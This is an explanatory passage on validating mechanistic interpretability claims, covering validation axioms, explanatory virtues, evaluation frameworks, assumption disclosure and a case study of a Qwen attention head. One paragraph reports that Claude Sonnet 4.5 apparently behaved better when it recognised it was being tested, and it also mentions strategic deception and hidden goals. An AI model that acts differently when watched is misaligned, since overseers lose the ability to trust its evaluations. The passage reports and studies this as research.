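A different kind of test can sometimes reveal problems that repeating the same test would miss. For example, Llama's apparent carry variable passed nearly all of its swap tests, but an ablation suggested that the model hardly needs it. Several groups of researchers have concluded that a claim about a mechanism should pass more than one kind of test. They disagree about which tests to combine, and other researchers doubt that the extra work is worthwhile when an explanation only has to be useful.

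### Four axioms

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four conditions, which they call axioms, for an explanation that describes a whole algorithm. The researcher divides the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. For each step $i$, the researcher supplies a function $\alpha_i$ that turns the network's activations after that step into the explanation's symbols, and a function $\gamma_i$ that turns symbols back into activations.

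Let $a_i$ be the network's activations after step $i$, $e_i$ the explanation's state when it has run from the input to step $i$, $g_i$ the explanation's version of step $i$ alone, and $F_i$ the rest of the network after that step. The axioms are:

| Axiom | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(a_i) = e_i$ | The explanation, run from the start, reaches the same state as the network |
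| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(a_i) = g_i(\alpha_{i-1}(a_{i-1}))$ | One step of the explanation, started from the network's own state, gives the network's next state |
| Prefix replaceability | $M(x) = F_i(\gamma_i(e_i))$ | The explanation can replace everything up to step $i$ without changing the output |
| Component replaceability | $M(x) = F_i(\gamma_i(g_i(\alpha_{i-1}(a_{i-1}))))$ | The explanation can replace step $i$ alone without changing the output |

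Each condition must hold at every step for at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of inputs. Researchers estimate $\varepsilon$ by counting failures on a test set.

Checking each step of an explanation separately isn't enough, because errors can add up. If an explanation has ten steps, and each is wrong on a different 10 per cent of inputs, then every step is 90 per cent accurate but the whole explanation could be wrong about every input.

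The equivalence axioms, unlike interchange interventions and causal scrubbing, check the intermediate steps directly, so they can expose a false explanation without any intervention. For example, suppose a network's only hidden neurons compute "a OR b" and "a AND b". Their activations are the same on (0, 1) and (1, 0), but One-alone needs different intermediate values on those two inputs, so no translation can make the two match on both inputs.

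There is no such protection if the network keeps the two inputs distinct, because a flexible enough $\alpha$ could then compute one-alone's steps itself, as in the theorem about unrestricted alignment maps. Checking the axioms also doesn't involve changing a step's value to see whether the output changes as predicted, so the axioms complement interchange interventions but can't replace them.

### Checking the axioms on two networks

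Palumbo and colleagues trained a small network, built like a language model, to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables satisfies every clause. Each formula had ten clauses, such as "x or not y", and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 possible assignments. The network was right 99.76 per cent of the time.

According to the explanation, the first layer parses the formula into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas satisfied by particular assignments, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. The parsing step matched the network on the entire test set when "x or y" and "y or x" counted as the same clause, but its error rate was 85 per cent when the order mattered.

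They tried two versions of the second step. In the simple version, a neuron is active whenever any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other version describes each neuron with a decision tree, which also allows some satisfying assignments to make it less active. These are the error rates, given as upper limits of 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Test of the explanation up to the 34 neurons | Simple version | Decision trees |
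|---|---|---|
| Predicted state differs from the network's | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Replacing the network's steps changes the output | 0.29% | 1.28% |

Someone who looked only at outputs would choose the simple version, which is also easier to understand, but the internal comparison favours the decision trees. That comparison is strict, because misjudging one neuron out of 34 counts as a failure. The good output scores also depended on setting active neurons to 2, well above the cut-off of 0.5 that Palumbo and colleagues used to read them. Without this amplification, replacement changed the output for 13.5 per cent of formulas with the simple version and 24.9 per cent with the decision trees.

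The second network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues had explained that it represents the numbers $a$ and $b$ as sines and cosines, combines these using trigonometric identities, and chooses the answer $c$ that maximises

$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a + b - c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113},$$

over five values of $k$. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right remainder, so the sum is then at its largest.

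*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* reports that this explanation passes all four axioms, including the two prefix axioms, for which the original work had given no evidence. Two calculations with continuous values almost never agree exactly, so the researchers had to decide which states count as equal. For the middle step, they counted two states as equal if both led to the same results later, and the match was perfect. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the estimated error rate was 100 per cent. They acknowledge that a definition based on later effects limits what the equivalence axioms can show about the internals. Such a definition makes the internal comparison much closer to another comparison of outputs.

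The axioms also set no threshold for how small $\varepsilon$ has to be. Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as necessary conditions that may not always be sufficient.

### Simplicity, unification and other virtues

When two explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one or the one that explains more. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) turn such preferences into a framework of "explanatory virtues", properties they believe make an explanation more likely to be true. They were motivated by the two earlier explanations for networks that combine rearrangements, which had each seemed valid but described contradictory mechanisms.

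Several of the virtues have a formula. *Accuracy* is the probability that the explanation $E$ assigns to the observations used to build it, and *fruitfulness* is the probability it assigns to new ones. *Co-explanation* measures how much better it predicts observations $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ together than separately:

$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

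For example, suppose a model fails at each of two tasks on half of its prompts, and an explanation traces both failures to one shared component. The tasks should then fail together on half of the prompts, compared with a quarter if the failures were independent. A prompt that produces both failures is therefore twice as likely under the explanation as under independence, which gives one bit in favour of treating the failures together. *Unification* is the average number of these bits over the observations expected under the explanation.

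An explanation $E$ is *hard to vary* if no small change to it improves the score $\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$, where $\text{Acc}$ is its accuracy and $k$ is its complexity. The complexity term penalises exceptions added to rescue an explanation. For example, an exception that raises the log-probability of the data by 4 bits but takes 10 bits to describe lowers the score by 6 bits.

Simplicity is harder to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the choice between them an open problem. Whether the two XOR algorithms are equally simple depends on how steps are counted. Each has three steps if "AND NOT" counts as one step, but if every NOT counts separately, not-both has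 four and one-alone has five.

Unification could distinguish them better. Suppose the network has a second output that computes "a AND b". Not-both already contains that step, while one-alone needs an extra step to explain both outputs. This is a reason to investigate not-both first, but the network may still calculate the two outputs separately. Ablating the supposedly shared neuron would test this, because it should disrupt both outputs if they do share it.

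Simplicity is a doubtful sign of truth in explanations of trained networks, which don't have to be easy to describe. In the satisfiability network, the simpler account of the neurons was less accurate. Virtues such as simplicity therefore seem more useful for choosing what to test than for deciding between explanations when a decisive test is available. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly, partly because such proofs measure accuracy and simplicity together. They find that circuit research does poorly on unification because it usually explains one task at a time.

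### Evaluation frameworks

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, want explanations to cover four levels. Their example is recalling that Paris is the capital of France:

1. *The problem.* Given a subject and a relation, supply the missing attribute.
2. *The algorithm.* Increase the scores of attributes associated with the subject and with the relation, combine the scores, and choose the highest.
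3. *The basic operations.* Look up stored associations, using a pattern in the input as the key.
4. *The implementation.* Particular layers of the network store and retrieve these associations.

Findings at one level limit what is plausible at the others. Vilas and colleagues cite research showing that locating a fact in a model's middle layers did not reliably tell researchers where to edit it. They suspect the researchers had found a relevant part without working out what it did. They also want tests to be *severe*, meaning that a false explanation would very probably fail them. Researchers can measure severity by trying a method on systems whose mechanism they already know.

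A more quantitative proposal comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They describe five dimensions of evaluation, state that "no single dimension suffices", and recommend reporting all five, including unfavourable results:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
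| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of prompts on which they have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive irrelevant changes? | Agreement across random seeds and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Share of performance lost after ablation |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in accuracy when people predict the model's behaviour |

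Llama's supposed carry shows why combining several kinds of evidence helps. It does well on swaps, but its necessity score is only about 0.003, meaning that ablating it removes about 0.3% of the model's accuracy.

Several dimensions can still share a weakness. Attribution faithfulness, completeness and causal validity all rely on interventions, so self-repair could distort all three at once. A low stability score is also ambiguous. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that an algorithm can stay fairly constant during training while the components that carry it out change, so a finding about the algorithm can be stable even if the list of components is not. They recommend revisiting such questions as evidence comes in rather than following a fixed checklist.

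### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a requirement about reporting. In econometrics, a causal claim is "identified" if it follows from the data together with stated assumptions. (This is related to Méloux and colleagues' use of the term, for criteria that exactly one explanation can meet.) Lin and Liu argue that interpretability researchers often report a good test score as if it supplied those assumptions. They summarise their objection as "Validation is not identification", and give examples for four methods:

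| Evidence that researchers report | Assumption that it leaves untested |
|---|---|
| Patching changes the output | The patch did not act through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Strengthening an autoencoder feature changes behaviour | The features are the model's own basic units |
| An alignment has a high interchange-intervention accuracy | The search found a real correspondence and did not construct one |
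| Ablating what a probe found has little effect | The model does not spread the information over other places |

Lin and Liu cite an experiment that casts doubt on the assumption about autoencoder features. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

Their disclosure rule has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
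2. If it does, name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the main assumptions were false.

The assumptions for the indirect object identification circuit would include that the circuit contains all the relevant pathways, that patching doesn't activate other pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

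*Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar proposal for scientific models. Each mechanistic explanation would come with a "mechanism card" that states its assumptions and at least one result that would rule it out.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to show that the problem is common. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so partly. The other two were mainly about how validation can fail. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand and only one person coded them, so this total of eight out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

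They then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders. Again, neither coder found a dedicated assumptions section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so this is almost no evidence about the papers' main text. Between 19 and 26 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the coders' disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the coders' agreement was 0.43 for substitution and 0.26 for disclosure of assumptions.

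Some of their criticism is also unfair. They fault Wang and colleagues for not addressing the possibility of parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised, but Makelov's paper came out a year after Wang's.

The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Writing down an assumption takes little work compared with the other requirements, and it shows readers what to test next. Lin and Liu accept that authors might fill the section with stock phrases, and want reviewers to look for real assumptions and possible refutations. The comparison with econometrics also suggests a higher standard than disclosure, because interpretability researchers can change one thing in a network and rerun it as often as their budget allows. Economists can't do this with an economy, so they often have to leave assumptions untested.

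### Cost, conflict and practical use

Every additional requirement takes time that researchers could spend on something else. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating all five dimensions may take too many resources for large studies, that human studies are slow, and that pass marks may be arbitrary. The requirements can also conflict. According to their survey, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Adding components makes a circuit more complete but less simple, so requiring high scores on everything might leave researchers with nothing to report.

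Some researchers would judge interpretability mainly by what people can do with it. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind said in a 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. It now measures progress with *proxy tasks*, objective tasks on current models that stand in for a longer-term safety goal. This goes further than the reply that explanations needn't be unique if they are useful, because it is a policy about which research to do.

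The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0 per cent, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The method worked even though the researchers understood little about how the model detected tests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) uses the case to argue that simple methods can beat complex ones.

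The DeepMind team also regrets how it worked on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It tracked how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of features, without knowing what a somewhat smaller error would mean. It learned more by testing whether classifiers built on the features worked better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not.

*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* defends a related standard: an interpretability method should beat the best alternative on a task that doesn't mention interpretability, because an illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it. For a fair comparison, the alternatives must get the same data. CHIVE applied this kind of standard when it compared interpretability tools with just reading the conversation. In a position paper, Barez, Haklay and colleagues likewise propose evaluating interpretability by whether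 it enables concrete decisions outside the field.

Practical success can be misleading too. The same post describes SHIFT, a method for training a classifier to recognise people's professions from their biographies without relying on gender. It identifies and ablates features related to gender. Its developers later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies worked about as well. SHIFT's success on this task is therefore weak evidence that the features revealed anything more than which words were gendered.

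The DeepMind team itself warns that a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team also notes that, in work like the Sonnet case, it is hard to verify that an intervention suppressed awareness of being tested and didn't change behaviour through some side effect. Saying that the intervention worked this way is a causal claim about a mechanism, so even a purely practical project may need the tests that its defenders hoped to avoid.

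This difficulty is greatest where interpretability has the most to offer. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that standard machine-learning methods are better for problems that are easy to detect in a model's behaviour. Interpretability should then concentrate on problems that are hard to detect that way, such as hidden goals. But if researchers cannot observe whether a model has a hidden goal, they can score a method for finding one only on models that have deliberately been given such a goal.

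A commenter on the DeepMind post objected on different grounds, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, so judging research by its likely impact would steer people away from important science. The DeepMind team does leave room for curiosity-driven exploration, but recommends limiting it to a set period and then finding an objective task to check the result. That task can be to predict something about the model, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, in which case judging the research by its practical use is the same as testing the explanation.

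### One claim under several tests

Suppose someone claims that an attention head in the first layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B signals whether to add or subtract clock times. This is the leading head in a set of five that matter for time arithmetic. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran several tests that bear on the claim.

| Test | Result | What it adds |
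|---|---|---|
| Ablate the five heads | The log-probability of the right answer falls by 1.875, against at most 0.486 on other kinds of task | The heads matter, and matter most for this task |
| Train a probe on the selected heads | It identifies the kind of task with 77 to 91 per cent accuracy across Qwen's sets of heads | Information about the task is present |
| Restore the leading head's normal activation | This repairs 82 per cent of the damage at the prompt's positions and 6 per cent at the answer's | The head's contribution is needed while the model reads the prompt |
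| Copy the activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt | The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rises by 1.209 | The activation carries something that affects the answer |
| Copy it from a prompt with the same operation | The log-probability of that prompt's answer rises by 1.338 | The effect is not specific to the operation |

Quirke concludes that the activation carries general context from the prompt and does not work as a switch for addition. The ablation result alone looks like strong evidence for a switch, because the log-probability falls by 1.875, which divides the probability by about 6.5. The probe and the restoration make a switch more plausible, and even the copied activation seems to support one until it is compared with the control.

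The failed transfer doesn't prove that the head has no part in choosing the operation. Other components also read the word that specifies subtraction, and they could override a single copied activation, just as one input to an AND gate can't turn it on alone. Quirke tested whether the method can detect a transferable state where one is known to exist. The method recovered known task directions in prompts that left the task open, but it found a state that could override the prompt in only one of three small networks trained to add and subtract. In all, the transfer tests covered about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and no tested head produced a clean transfer.

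The disclosure rule would have revealed the problem before the experiment. A researcher claiming that the head chooses the operation would have to state the assumption that the head's activation means the same thing in another prompt, and say what result would count against that assumption. Barez and colleagues' framework would add a check that the result holds under paraphrasing.

The number of these tests worth running depends on how the claim will be used. The ablation is enough for someone who wants to impair Qwen's time arithmetic, provided that the damage to other tasks is acceptable. But someone who wants to make Qwen add when the prompt says subtract needs the transfer to work, and the first three results would have misled them.
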